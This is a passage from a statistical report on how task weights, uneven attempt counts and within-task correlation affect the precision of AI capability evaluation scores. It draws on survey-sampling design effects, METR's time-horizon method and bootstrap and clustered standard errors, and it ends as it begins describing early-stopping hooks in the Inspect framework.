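The size of the error depends on which tasks are hard. Take the log with tasks 9 and 10 as the critical ones, and suppose the model's true success rate is 2 per cent on each of them and 50 per cent on each of the others. The threat-weighted score centres on 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 50 = 21.2 per cent. On the fixed-task reading the variance is

- critical tasks: 2 × 0.30² × 0.0196 / 2 = 0.00176
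- light tasks: 0.05² × 0.25 × (4 / 10 + 4 / 5) = 0.00075

for a total of 0.00251 and a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Kish's formula multiplies 0.212 × 0.788 by Σ W_i² / n_i, which is 0.093, and gives 0.0155. This is about six times too large, with a standard error of 12.5 points. The formula gives each critical task the variance of an attempt that passes 21 per cent of the time, when these attempts nearly always fail and so vary very little.

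If the rates are reversed, so that the model passes 50 per cent of its attempts on the critical tasks and 2 per cent on the others, the expected score is 30.8 per cent. The true variance is 0.0226, and Kish's formula gives 0.0198, which is 12 per cent too small. The true standard error is 15.0 points, and the formula gives 14.1.

The reassuring pattern so far, a large overstatement on one side and a small understatement on the other, depends on the success rate of 50 per cent. In an inability argument, success rates are low on all tasks, and at low rates the variance of an attempt is nearly proportional to its success rate. If the model passes 10 per cent of its attempts on the critical tasks and 1 per cent on the others, Kish's formula gives a variance of 0.0056 when the true value is 0.0081, an understatement of 31 per cent. The true standard error is 9.0 points, but the formula gives 7.5.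 If every success is on the critical tasks, the understatement approaches 38 per cent as the rates fall towards zero.

These comparisons also depend on how the evaluator estimates σ². Kalton and colleagues use the weighted success rate, as the calculations above do. Using the pooled rate instead can give a much larger error. When the model passes half its attempts on the critical tasks and 2 per cent on the rest, the expected pooled rate is 5 per cent, since only 4 of the 64 attempts are on critical tasks. Combining p(1 − p), with p at 5 per cent, with Kish's effect gives a standard error of 6.6 points, less than half the true 15.0.

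Two attempts at a task are too few to estimate its variance directly instead of using Kish's formula. If the true success rate on each critical task is 10 per cent, all four attempts fail about 66 per cent of the time. Both tasks then have an estimated variance of zero, although they contribute more than 99 per cent of the true variance of the score.

### Corrections from survey statistics

Survey statisticians have known about the condition for decades and have proposed several corrections, most of them for surveys that deliberately sample some units at higher rates. Spencer models the outcome y of each unit as a straight line in its selection probability P, with intercept α, plus an error. If R is the correlation between y and P, s is the standard deviation of y, and the CV is that of the weights, the design effect for an estimated total is approximately

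design effect (total) = (1 − R²)(1 + CV²) + (α / s)² CV²

If the selection probability predicts the outcome well, R² is high and most of Kish's penalty disappears. The second term is a loss of precision that affects only totals. A surveyor estimates a total by adding up weighted outcomes without dividing by the sum of the weights, so the estimate changes whenever the sampled weights add up to more or less than usual. If the outcome is exactly proportional to the selection probability, both terms are zero and every sample gives the right total.

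Zipf and Valliant (2026), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, apply this to mental health organisations from a 1998 survey. They draw a sample of 50 with probability proportional to the number of beds and look at total spending. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.26, for an effective sample size of 8, while Spencer's gives 0.71, for an effective sample size of about 70. The sample is well suited to measuring spending because it includes more of the larger organisations, which spend more. Zipf and Valliant call Kish's figure "completely misleading" in this case.

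A capability score is a mean, because its weights add to 1. Inho Park and Hyunshik Lee, writing in The Survey Statistician (2002), show that the design effect of a mean can be very different from that of a total. For a mean, the correction becomes

design effect (mean) = (1 − R²)(1 + CV²) + (R / CV_P)² CV²

where CV_P is the coefficient of variation of the selection probabilities. When R is 0 this reduces to Kish's 1 + CV², while the formula for a total keeps an extra term that is large for any outcome that varies little relative to its mean. Body mass index is such an outcome. Zipf and Valliant computed design effects from a US health survey and found 2.04 for its mean and 20.7 for its total, with the same people and the same weights.

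Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, study weights that compensate for survey nonresponse. The surveyor sorts the sample into cells, such as age groups, and gives more weight to respondents in cells with many missing answers. They found that weighting can reduce the variance if the cells predict the outcome, whereas Kish's formula never gives a reduction. Their refinement applies 1 + CV² only to the variance within cells and puts differences between cells in a separate term that the weights do not inflate.

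They tested this by simulating 1,000 samples for each of many combinations of settings. In one, the sample had 400 people, 52 per cent responded, and the cells strongly predicted both response and outcome. The weighted mean had a typical error of 1.06, while Kish's formula predicted 1.41. The unweighted mean had an error of 7.02, mostly bias. When the cells predicted response but were unrelated to the outcome, Kish's formula was nearly right, predicting an error of 1.61 for the weighted mean when the actual error was 1.66. The unweighted mean had a smaller error of 1.07.

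When Kish's formula is wrong in surveys, it usually makes the estimate look less precise than it is. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* found large overestimates of the design effect in 10,000 samples from an artificial population of 50,000 tax returns of US non-profit organisations. Such overestimates are expected when surveyors sample large, variable units at high rates and so give them small weights. The evaluators in the ten-task log have done the reverse if the critical tasks had two attempts each, so they cannot rely on the survey results to conclude that Kish's formula is cautious.

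The survey corrections do not solve this problem either. Spencer's formula and Park and Lee's apply to the log if each attempt is treated as a random draw with a selection probability inversely proportional to its weight. Little and Vartivarian's applies if tasks are treated as cells and the between-cell term is dropped, since that term disappears when the weights are fixed in advance. The table compares the resulting design effects with the actual ones for a fixed set of tasks.

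| | Critical tasks at 2%, others at 50% | Critical tasks at 50%, others at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual design effect | 0.96 | 6.8 |
| Kish | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Spencer (for a total) | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| Park and Lee (for a mean) | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Little and Vartivarian | 8.6 | 0.8 |

Park and Lee's formula uses R only as a square, so the correction lowers Kish's figure in both columns, when it should raise it in the right-hand one. Part of the gap between their figures and the actual design effects arises because their sampling scheme leaves the number of attempts on each task to chance, but even under that scheme the actual design effects would be 2.3 and 7.8. Little and Vartivarian's formula is even less accurate, because it pools the variance within tasks and nearly all the data come from the eight light tasks. An evaluator who used it in the right-hand column would report that the weighted score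 is more precise than a score from 64 independent attempts, when it is only as precise as one from about 9.

These formulas were built for outcomes such as spending or income, and they treat the variance as roughly constant once the model has accounted for the mean. In a pass-or-fail test, the variance changes with the success rate, which may change with the weight. Park and Lee conclude more generally that the design effect of a mean depends on the outcome's distribution and on how the outcome relates to the weights, so no formula that uses only the weights can be right for every outcome.

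What the weights do provide is a worst case. On the fixed-task reading, the variance of the score is a sum over tasks of W_i p_i(1 − p_i) multiplied by the attempt weight W_i / n_i. Replacing each attempt weight with the largest one can only increase the sum. The remaining sum, Σ W_i p_i(1 − p_i), is at most S(1 − S), where S is the true weighted score, because differences between tasks can only lower it. So

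design effect ≤ N × largest attempt weight

When tasks 9 and 10 are critical, the largest attempt weight in the log is 0.15, so the design effect is at most 64 × 0.15 = 9.6. Whatever the success rates are, the score is at least as precise as one from 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 independent attempts, compared with 10.8 under Kish's formula. At a true score of 5 per cent, the bound gives a standard error of at most 8.4 points, and Kish's formula gives 6.6. For the task-averaged score, the largest attempt weight is 0.05, so the minimum is 20 attempts, compared with Kish's 45.5. An evaluator who has only a few attempts on the critical tasks and no reliable idea of their difficulty should use the bound. It does not cover claims about a wider class of tasks, for which differences between tasks add variance.

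### Trimming heavy weights

When a few weights are extreme, survey statisticians often reduce them. They may cap every weight at some maximum (trimming) or move all the weights part of the way towards the average (shrinking). Both methods reduce variance but introduce bias, because the estimate no longer gives each unit its proper share. If the evaluator moves every weight halfway to the average, the CV in Kish's formula halves and the CV² falls to a quarter. The threat weights become 0.20 and 0.075, the task-level effect drops from 2.0 to 1.25, and the effective number of tasks rises from five to eight.

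A surveyor can judge the trade-off between bias and variance by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The table applies this measure to the log, assuming true success rates of 10 per cent on tasks 9 and 10 and 1 per cent on the others. The last column gives the square root of the mean squared error, measured against the original threat-weighted score.

| Weight of each critical task | Weight of each other task | Average score over many repetitions | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
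|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.4% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 | 4.6% | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.8% | 3.2 | 4.8 |

By this standard, shrinking is a clear improvement, and discarding the threat weights is better still. But if the threshold is 5 per cent, the true threat-weighted score is above it, while the shrunken estimate is centred below it no matter how many attempts the evaluators add.

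There is still a reasonable case for shrinking the weights. The evaluator seldom knows whether a critical task matters six times as much as another or only three times, so weights of 0.20 may be as defensible as weights of 0.30. With the original weights, one pass on task 9 moves the score by 15 points, so a single lucky attempt or scoring error can change the result a lot. And if the critical tasks are harder than the others, shrinking raises the expected score. With the rates in the table swapped, the threat-weighted score would centre on 4.6 per cent and the shrunken one on 6.4 per cent, so shrinking would err on the side of caution.

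The argument against trimming is that the weights define what the score measures. In a survey, a country's average income doesn't depend on the statistician's weights, and trimming them is a way to estimate it with less error. In a capability test, the weights are part of the definition of a danger-weighted success rate. An evaluator who lowers a critical task's weight to make the score less noisy therefore changes the claim, when the noise came from running only two attempts on that task.

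The evaluator could keep the original claim by adding an allowance for bias to the upper limit. In the example, moving the weights halfway to the average changes the expected score by 0.2 times the difference between the success rates on the critical and the light tasks. To bound the bias, the evaluator therefore has to bound the success rate on the critical tasks, for which there are only four attempts. Even if the model passed just one of the four, its true success rate could still be 75 per cent, since a model with that rate would do that badly about one time in twenty. The allowance could be as large as 15 points, more than the trimming saved.

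Using the data to choose how far to shrink does not help much either. Little and Vartivarian simulated a composite method that estimates the mean squared error of the weighted and unweighted means and picks the mean with the smaller estimate. It was the best of the three methods overall. But when the weights only added noise, its typical error was 1.41, about midway between 1.07 for the unweighted mean and 1.66 for the weighted one, because it is often hard to tell from a single sample which mean is better. Their samples had at least 400 people, so an evaluator with 64 attempts, four of them on the critical tasks, has much less data for making that choice.

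If the experts do not believe in a ratio of six, they should agree on a smaller one before the test starts, and the evaluator can use Kish's formula to check how much precision would be lost under each proposal. If they do believe in it, the weights should stay and the critical tasks should get more attempts. With ten attempts on each critical task instead of two, and the other counts unchanged, the standard error at the success rates in the table would fall from 9.0 to 4.1 points, and the expected score would still be 6.4 per cent.

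## How the two design effects combine

A threat-weighted score from an uneven run log loses precision in two ways. The weights concentrate the score on a few tasks, and the attempts on any one task partly repeat each other. Surveyors face the same two losses, and in 1987 Kish proposed that they multiply the two design effects:

design effect = weighting effect × [1 + (b̄ − 1)ρ]

Here b̄ is the average number of observations per cluster, or attempts per task in a capability test. Kish relied on intuition for this product and conceded that his treatment "may be incomplete and imperfect". The organisers of the European Social Survey still chose the formula for planning their sample sizes.

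### The model behind the product

Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, supplied a derivation twelve years later. In their model every observation has the same variance σ², two observations in the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and observations in different clusters have none. Each observation then adds its squared weight times σ² to the variance of a weighted sum, and each ordered pair within a cluster adds the product of its two weights times ρσ². Dividing by the variance of the same number of independent, equally weighted observations gives Kish's product, except that a different average, b*, takes the place of b̄:

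b* = Σ (total weight of a cluster)² / Σ (weight of an observation)²

The upper sum runs over clusters and the lower one over observations. In a capability test, all attempts on task i have the same weight, W_i / n_i. Their total weight is W_i, and their squared weights add up to n_i × (W_i / n_i)², or W_i² / n_i. So

b* = Σ W_i² / Σ (W_i² / n_i)

The weighting effect in the product is Kish's effect at the attempt level, N Σ (W_i² / n_i), which gives

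design effect = N Σ (W_i² / n_i) × [1 + (b* − 1)ρ]

Multiplying out the bracket shows that this agrees with the general variance formula. The terms without b* give N(1 − ρ) Σ (W_i² / n_i). In the term with b*, the sum in the weighting effect cancels the lower sum of b* and leaves Nρ Σ W_i². Together they make

N Σ W_i² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n_i]

which is the variance of a weighted score divided by σ² / N. The two formulas are therefore identical for any weights and any attempt counts, as long as every task has the same σ² and ρ.

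b* is a harmonic mean of the attempt counts, with task i weighted in proportion to W_i², so it lies between the smallest and largest counts. If every task has n attempts, b* equals n regardless of the weights, and Kish's original product is exact. With the threat weights, the planned test of ten attempts on each of ten tasks would have had a design effect of 2.0 × 3.7 = 7.4, making its 100 attempts equivalent to 13.5 independent ones.

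With the counts that the evaluators actually completed, b* depends on the weights. The table uses a ρ of 0.3.

| Score | Weighting effect | b* | Clustering effect | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.00 | 7.94 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 20.8 |
| Task-averaged | 1.41 | 4.55 | 2.06 | 2.91 | 22.0 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 10 attempts each | 1.47 | 8.70 | 3.31 | 4.87 | 13.1 |
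| Threat weights, critical tasks have 5 attempts each | 2.59 | 4.94 | 2.18 | 5.65 | 11.3 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 2 attempts each | 5.95 | 2.15 | 1.35 | 8.01 | 8.0 |

Under the threat weights, the two effects move in opposite directions as the number of attempts on the critical tasks changes. With ten attempts on each critical task, no single attempt has much weight, but many of the attempts on those tasks repeat each other. With two attempts on each, there is little repetition, but four attempts carry 60 per cent of the score. Overall, ten attempts give a more precise estimate, with an effective sample size of 13.1 against 8.0. At a true success rate of 5 per cent, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points with ten attempts and 7.7 with two.

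That advantage depends heavily on ρ. Eight more attempts on each critical task would raise the effective sample size from 9.6 to 24.6 if ρ were 0.1, but only from 5.8 to 6.5 if ρ were 0.744, the median in Zhou and colleagues' programming tests.

### Counting the same imbalance twice

An evaluator who wants the design effect of the task-averaged score may mistake the pooled rate's design effect for the clustering effect and multiply it by the weighting effect. The pooled figure already includes the extra loss from uneven counts, so multiplying includes that loss twice. On the log, this gives 3.08 × 1.41 = 4.34, while the correct value is 2.91. The mistake lowers the effective sample size from 22.0 to 14.8 and raises the standard error at a 5 per cent success rate from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points.

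The 3.08 comes from a b* of 7.94, which applies only when a task with ten attempts has five times the weight of a task with two. Task-averaging removes that difference in weight, and the 1.41 is the design effect of removing it. Using both numbers therefore includes a loss of precision that the task-averaged score does not have.

The same mistake can also make a score look more precise than it is. The table compares the correct effective sample size with those from three shortcuts. "Average count" is Kish's product with the plain average of 6.4 attempts. "Double count" is the mistake just described. "Survey approximation" is a formula from Lynn and Gabler that survey designers use when planning a sample.

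| Score | Correct | Average count | Double count | Survey approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-averaged | 22.0 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 10 attempts each | 13.1 | 16.6 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 5 attempts each | 11.3 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 2 attempts each | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Every shortcut overstates the precision when the critical tasks have ten attempts, the case an evaluator would hope for. The average attempt count does so because most of the score comes from tasks with more attempts than average. AI evaluations still usually use the average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) and Anglin both put the mean cluster size into the design effect, and neither paper deals with weights that differ between tasks.

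Gabler and colleagues concluded that Kish's formula gives a conservative value for the real design effect. Their proof shows that b* is never larger than a weighted average of the cluster sizes. If weights vary within clusters, as they do when a surveyor interviews one person from each household, b* is smaller than that average and the surveyor has some margin. But all attempts on a task share one weight, so the two are equal and there is no margin. The proof also doesn't cover the plain average of the cluster sizes, which can be well below b*.

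Lynn and Gabler (2005), in *Approximations to b∗ in the Prediction of Design Effects*, compared average cluster size with b* in 15 national samples from the first round of the European Social Survey, conducted in 2002 and 2003. The average was a reasonable approximation to b* in most countries, including Austria (7.1 against a b* of 6.5), Great Britain (12.3 against 11.1) and Italy (10.9 against 11.0). Norway was the exception, with an average of 18.7 people per cluster and a b* of 44.1, because its sampling plan called for clusters of very different sizes.

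The choice between the average cluster size and b* matters more when ρ is larger. *Design Effects for Multiple Design Samples* (Gabler, Häder and Lynn, 2006) reports that the survey's planners assumed a ρ of 0.02 where no earlier estimate was available. At that value, Norway's clustering effect is 1.35 using the average cluster size and 1.86 using b*. With the same clusters and a ρ of 0.3, the two figures would be 6.3 and 13.9. A social survey that uses the average instead of b* would therefore have about a quarter less precision than claimed, and a capability test with a ρ of 0.3 could have less than half the precision claimed.

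Lynn and Gabler proposed a better approximation for surveyors who do not yet have any data:

b* ≈ b̄ × (1 + CV² of the cluster sizes) / (1 + CV² of the weights)

The division removes the double counting. In Norway the approximation gives 43.3, close to the true 44.1, and it is closer to b* than the plain average in 10 of the 15 countries. It assumes that each cluster contains the same mix of weights, which is roughly true when the weights reflect household size and households are similar everywhere. It did badly in Israel, giving 9.3 against a b* of 11.8, because the surveyors had also sampled some regions at higher rates. A capability test violates this assumption completely, because weights differ only between tasks. Evaluators don't need the approximation anyway, because a finished log contains everything needed to calculate b* exactly.

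Gabler, Häder and Lynn add two conditions for the product, that the weights be unrelated to the outcome and to b*. They also work through national samples whose two parts have different designs. Germany's sample covered the East at a higher rate than the West. The design effect was 1.39 in one part and 1.35 in the other, but 1.51 for the whole country, because sampling the two parts at different rates further reduces precision.

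Capability tests have a similar problem if ρ differs between kinds of task. Suppose tasks 9 and 10 are critical and have a ρ of 0.7, while the other eight have 0.3. The average ρ over the ten tasks is 0.38, which gives an effective sample size of 7.5. Using each task's own ρ in the variance formula gives 6.2, because the two critical tasks, with their higher ρ, supply 95 per cent of the variance.

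### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

As the attempt counts grow, the term (1 − ρ) / n_i shrinks towards zero for every task, and the variance of the score falls towards σ²ρ Σ W_i². The effective sample size therefore cannot pass

ceiling = 1 / (ρ × Σ W_i²)

With equal weights, Σ W_i² is 1 / K, so the ceiling is K / ρ, as in the equal-count formula, or 33.3 for the ten tasks. With the threat weights, Σ W_i² is 0.2, so the ceiling is 1 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 16.7. The ceiling does not depend on which tasks are critical or how many attempts they got.

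*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many human votes it takes to rank two AI models, inverts the formula for a single cluster to find the number of observations that a target effective sample size requires. The same algebra works for a weighted test with n attempts on every task and a target of E:

n = (1 − ρ) E Σ W_i² / (1 − ρ E Σ W_i²)

With the threat weights, an effective sample size of 12 takes 6 attempts on each task, or 60 in all. Reaching 15 takes 21 attempts per task, 16 takes 56, and 16.5 takes 231. Going from 12 to 16.5 therefore raises the total from 60 to 2,310 attempts but adds the equivalent of only 4.5 independent attempts. The effective sample size cannot reach 16.7, where the denominator is zero, however many attempts the evaluator runs.

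The ceiling is also a check on other calculations. The survey approximation in the table above gave an effective sample size of 18.8 for one of the threat-weighted cases, which is impossible because it exceeds the ceiling. Using the task-level weighting effect of 2.0 in the product instead of the attempt-level one is a worse error. If tasks 9 and 10 are critical, it gives a design effect of 2.0 × 1.35 = 2.7 and an effective sample size of 23.8, which is three times the true figure and well over the ceiling.

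At a true score of 5 per cent, an effective sample size of 16.7 means a standard error of 5.3 points. Such a test is of little use to an evaluator who wants to show that a model scores below 5 per cent on the whole class of tasks, however many attempts she runs. Adding new tasks raises the ceiling on effective sample size. If four critical tasks shared the 60 per cent instead of two, with the light tasks unchanged, Σ W_i² would fall to 0.11 and the ceiling would rise to 30.3. Trimming the weights also raises the ceiling, but it changes the claim, for the reasons already given.

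The ceiling applies only to claims about a wider class of tasks. If the claim is only about the tasks tested, precision keeps improving as the evaluator adds attempts.

### Weights, families and attempts in METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs a test in which nearly all of these complications occur together. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes the method in enough detail to trace how it uses the weights.

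The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 fairly similar tasks. A model typically gets 8 attempts per task, with some variation. METR assumes that the model's success rate falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer, and looks for the curve under which the observed results are most likely. Task t contributes

w_t × [S_t log p_t + (1 − S_t) log(1 − p_t)]

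where S_t is the observed success rate on the task, p_t is the rate that the curve predicts, and the weight w_t is 1 / √(family size).

Because S_t is a rate, a task's influence on the curve doesn't depend on its number of attempts. A task with 4 attempts counts as much as one with 8, so METR's fit is closer to the task-averaged score than to the pooled one. An evaluator who entered every attempt as a separate observation, the usual input format for many statistical packages, would unintentionally fit the pooled version.

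METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a family with one task. It would have 16 times the influence if all tasks had equal weights, and the same influence if each task were weighted by one over the family size. The largest task weight is √20, or about 4.5, times the smallest, so by the bound for any set of weights, Kish's effect over tasks is at most 1.67. METR found that dropping the weights changed its time horizons by less than 10 per cent.

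METR computes its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap resamples the data at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of these results estimates how much the result would vary if the whole test were run again. METR samples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and recomputes the weights for each sample. The intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions.

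METR judges that the choice of tasks accounts for most of that width. Part of its evidence is that leaving out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are public cut the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few long machine-learning tasks. METR's earlier expansion of the suite also points to the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

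There is also evidence that ρ is high here. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking new models, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third all had a success rate of one half, ρ would be 0.67, and if their rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 0.78. Both figures are slightly too high, since a task that the agent passes 90 per cent of the time will often show a perfect record. More attempts per task would therefore narrow METR's intervals very little. One alternative model in the March note sets the correlation between attempts to 0.1, which looks far too low next to the GPT-5 figures.

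The bootstrap covers only the randomness that comes from drawing families, tasks and attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as known, and the intervals widened by 14 per cent. The bootstrap also refits the same assumed curve to each resample, so it cannot show whether that curve has the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

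METR's correction of 3 March 2026 removed a penalty term that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, but left the family weights in place. In November, METR published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The March figures for tasks, families and attempts describe the suite before that change, and new tasks of a different kind would alter the family sizes and the correlations within families.

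### A larger Kish effect with a smaller variance

Kish's formula alone can be the wrong way to judge METR's weights. It is lowest for equal weights, so it makes METR's look wasteful. Suppose a small suite has 20 tasks, 16 in one family and four that belong to no family. There is no noise between attempts, so each task has an exact score, and each score has a variance of 1. The scores of two tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.5.

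The average of the 16 related tasks then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 / 16 = 0.53. Sixteen tasks have only about half the variance of one, because they share whatever makes the family easy or hard for the model. With equal weights the family has 80 per cent of the score, and the variance is

0.8² × 0.53 + 4 × 0.05² = 0.35

The table repeats this for the other two sets of weights. In b*, the family counts as a cluster of 16 and each single task as a cluster of one.

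| Task weights | Family's share of the score | Kish effect | b* | Variance of the score | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.80 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| One over the root of family size | 0.50 | 1.56 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| One over family size | 0.20 | 3.25 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 5.5 |

Kish's effect more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while the variance falls by nearly half. The product formula reproduces this fall because b* falls faster than Kish's effect rises. With equal weights it gives 1 × (1 + 12 × 0.5) = 7.0, and with weights of one over family size it gives 3.25 × (1 + 0.23 × 0.5) = 3.6. Dividing each result by the 20 tasks gives the variances in the table. An evaluator who looked only at Kish's effect would conclude that the inverse-size weights reduce the 20 tasks to an effective 6, and would choose equal weights, which reduce them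 to fewer than 3.

The best weighting depends on the correlation within a family. In this suite, equal weights are best when the correlation is below about 0.08, inverse-root weights between 0.08 and 0.43, and inverse-size weights above that. METR's choice of inverse-root weights is therefore reasonable for an evaluator who believes that similar tasks are moderately correlated but has no good estimate of how much. Over most of the range, these weights are at worst slightly less precise than the best alternative.

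The weights also change what the score measures, as threat weights do. If the model passes 80 per cent of attempts in the large family and 20 per cent elsewhere, the expected score is 68 per cent with equal weights, 50 per cent with inverse-root weights and 32 per cent with inverse-size weights. Lower variance is a reason to choose one of the three only after the evaluator has decided whether the large family deserves most of the score.

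Noise between attempts adds a third level. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns sets of prompts, rewordings of each prompt and repeated runs, gives the variance for three levels with fixed weights. In this report's terms, with V_f for the weight of family f,

variance = σ²_family Σ V_f² + σ²_task Σ W_i² + σ²_attempt Σ (W_i² / n_i)

According to the paper, the number of units multiplied by the sum of their squared weights does not always give the design effect. The formula needs extra terms when shocks affect many runs at once, when variances are unequal, or when the weights are estimated from the data.

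METR's tracking page lists 6 runs per task for its test, while the March note gives 8 as typical. The formula shows how much this difference matters for the 20-task suite, with a ρ of 0.744 between attempts on the same task and, as before, a correlation of 0.5 between the true success rates of tasks in the same family. Under these assumptions, families and tasks each account for 37 per cent of the variance of a single attempt, and inconsistency between attempts accounts for the remaining 26 per cent. Going from 8 attempts to 6 raises the variance of the score by 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, depending on the weights, which has no practical effect on intervals that span a factor of two each way.

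### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

The product formula requires a value for ρ and assumes that every task has the same variance. Two other methods avoid both by estimating the spread between tasks directly from the results.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. An ordinary standard error adds up the squared distances between each result and the mean. The clustered version also adds the products of those distances for every pair of results in the same cluster, so it increases when results in a cluster are high or low together. He found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 with ten versions of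 each problem.

For a weighted score S with tasks as the clusters, the method reduces to

standard error = √ Σ W_i² (p_i − S)²

The standard error formula does not include ρ or the number of attempts. A task with only two attempts still raises the standard error, because its success rate is noisier and tends to be further from S.

The drawback is that the estimate comes from very few numbers. In the log with tasks 9 and 10 as the critical ones and one pass on each, the score is 30 per cent and the clustered standard error is 9.5 points. If both passes had come from task 9, the score would still be 30 per cent, but the clustered standard error would be 23.2 points. The product formula gives 16.2 points in both cases because the score is the only result it uses. With two attempts at each critical task, which pattern occurs is largely luck.

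The clustered variance estimate is also too small on average, because heavy tasks pull S towards their own scores and so look closer to the mean than they are. With ten equally weighted tasks, it is 10 per cent too low, and the usual correction, multiplying by K / (K − 1), fixes this. With the threat weights, two attempts on each critical task and a ρ of 0.3, it is 37 per cent too low, and still 30 per cent too low after the correction. The method needs many clusters, none of which dominates. Miller's benchmarks, with hundreds of clusters, easily meet this condition.

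Bootstraps have the same weakness with few tasks, since they too estimate the variation between tasks from the sampled tasks. In a pilot, *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office assistants in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 between attempts on the same task. It therefore averages the attempts on each task and resamples whole tasks 10,000 times, a procedure it calls conservative. That is true compared with resampling single attempts, but with the 20 ordinary tasks in the benchmark's catalogue, resampling tasks still understates the variance by about 5 per cent on average.

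Resampling at several levels introduces an error in the opposite direction. The observed success rates already differ between tasks partly because of luck in the attempts, so drawing tasks at random reproduces that luck, and drawing attempts within each task adds some of it again. For the task-averaged score on the log, this extra noise partly cancels the error from having few tasks, and the bootstrap variance is on average 13 per cent too high at a ρ of 0.3 and 5 per cent too low at 0.744. Resampling tasks within families has a similar effect. In a suite of three-task families with a correlation of 0.5, the additional draw inflates the variance by about 17 per cent. METR's many small families may make its intervals slightly too wide for this reason, but leaving out the family level would cause a much larger error.

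The bootstrap is best justified when an estimate has no simple variance formula. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimator is complicated. METR's time horizon, the point where a fitted curve crosses 50 per cent, is a complicated estimator, unlike a weighted average of success rates.

Whichever method evaluators use, they have to decide which levels count as random, and published tests differ on this:

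- *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resamples attempts within each task but never the tasks, on the ground that the tasks are the same in every experiment. This is the fixed-task reading.
- *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate apps, resamples scenarios, settings and attempts inside each app but keeps the apps fixed. Its intervals therefore describe new scenarios in the same apps.
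- METR resamples everything, so its intervals describe a new suite of tasks.

Each of these intervals suits a particular claim and can be badly off for another. When METR compared its old and new software for running the tests, the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. METR pointed out that this was weak reassurance, because both sets of estimates used the same tasks, while the intervals were wide enough to allow for different ones. Conversely, a cybersecurity evaluator who resampled only attempts would get an interval far too narrow for what an attacker might manage on a different target. Even when the claim covers only the tasks tested, resampling attempts works badly if there are few attempts per task. With two attempts on a task, it captures on average only half of the variance between attempts.

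For a log with ten tasks and heavy weights on two of them, the product formula is more stable if the evaluator takes ρ from a larger body of similar tests and tries several values. For a suite with dozens of families and no dominant weights, clustered standard errors or a bootstrap over families are better because they don't require guessing ρ or assuming equal variances. All three methods treat attempt counts as fixed, so none can correct for counts that depended on earlier results.

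## Early stopping and the bias it brings

When a task's earlier results determine how many more attempts it gets, the average score becomes biased. A design effect corrects only the score's precision, so it can't remove this bias. Clustered standard errors and a bootstrap can't either, because all three methods use the recorded successes and attempts without accounting for how the number of attempts was chosen.

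Averaging by task was enough when the evaluators decided in advance to make more attempts on hard tasks, because each task's measured success rate was still right on average. If the number of attempts depends on the results, the success rates for individual tasks are biased too.

### Stopping rules in Inspect

Many evaluators run their tests in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page of the documentation, describes four functions that an evaluator can write to control when a test stops. Inspect calls them at fixed points:

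- `start_task` runs once, when the test begins.
- `schedule_sample` runs before each attempt and can return an instruction to skip it.
- `complete_sample` runs after each attempt and receives its scores.
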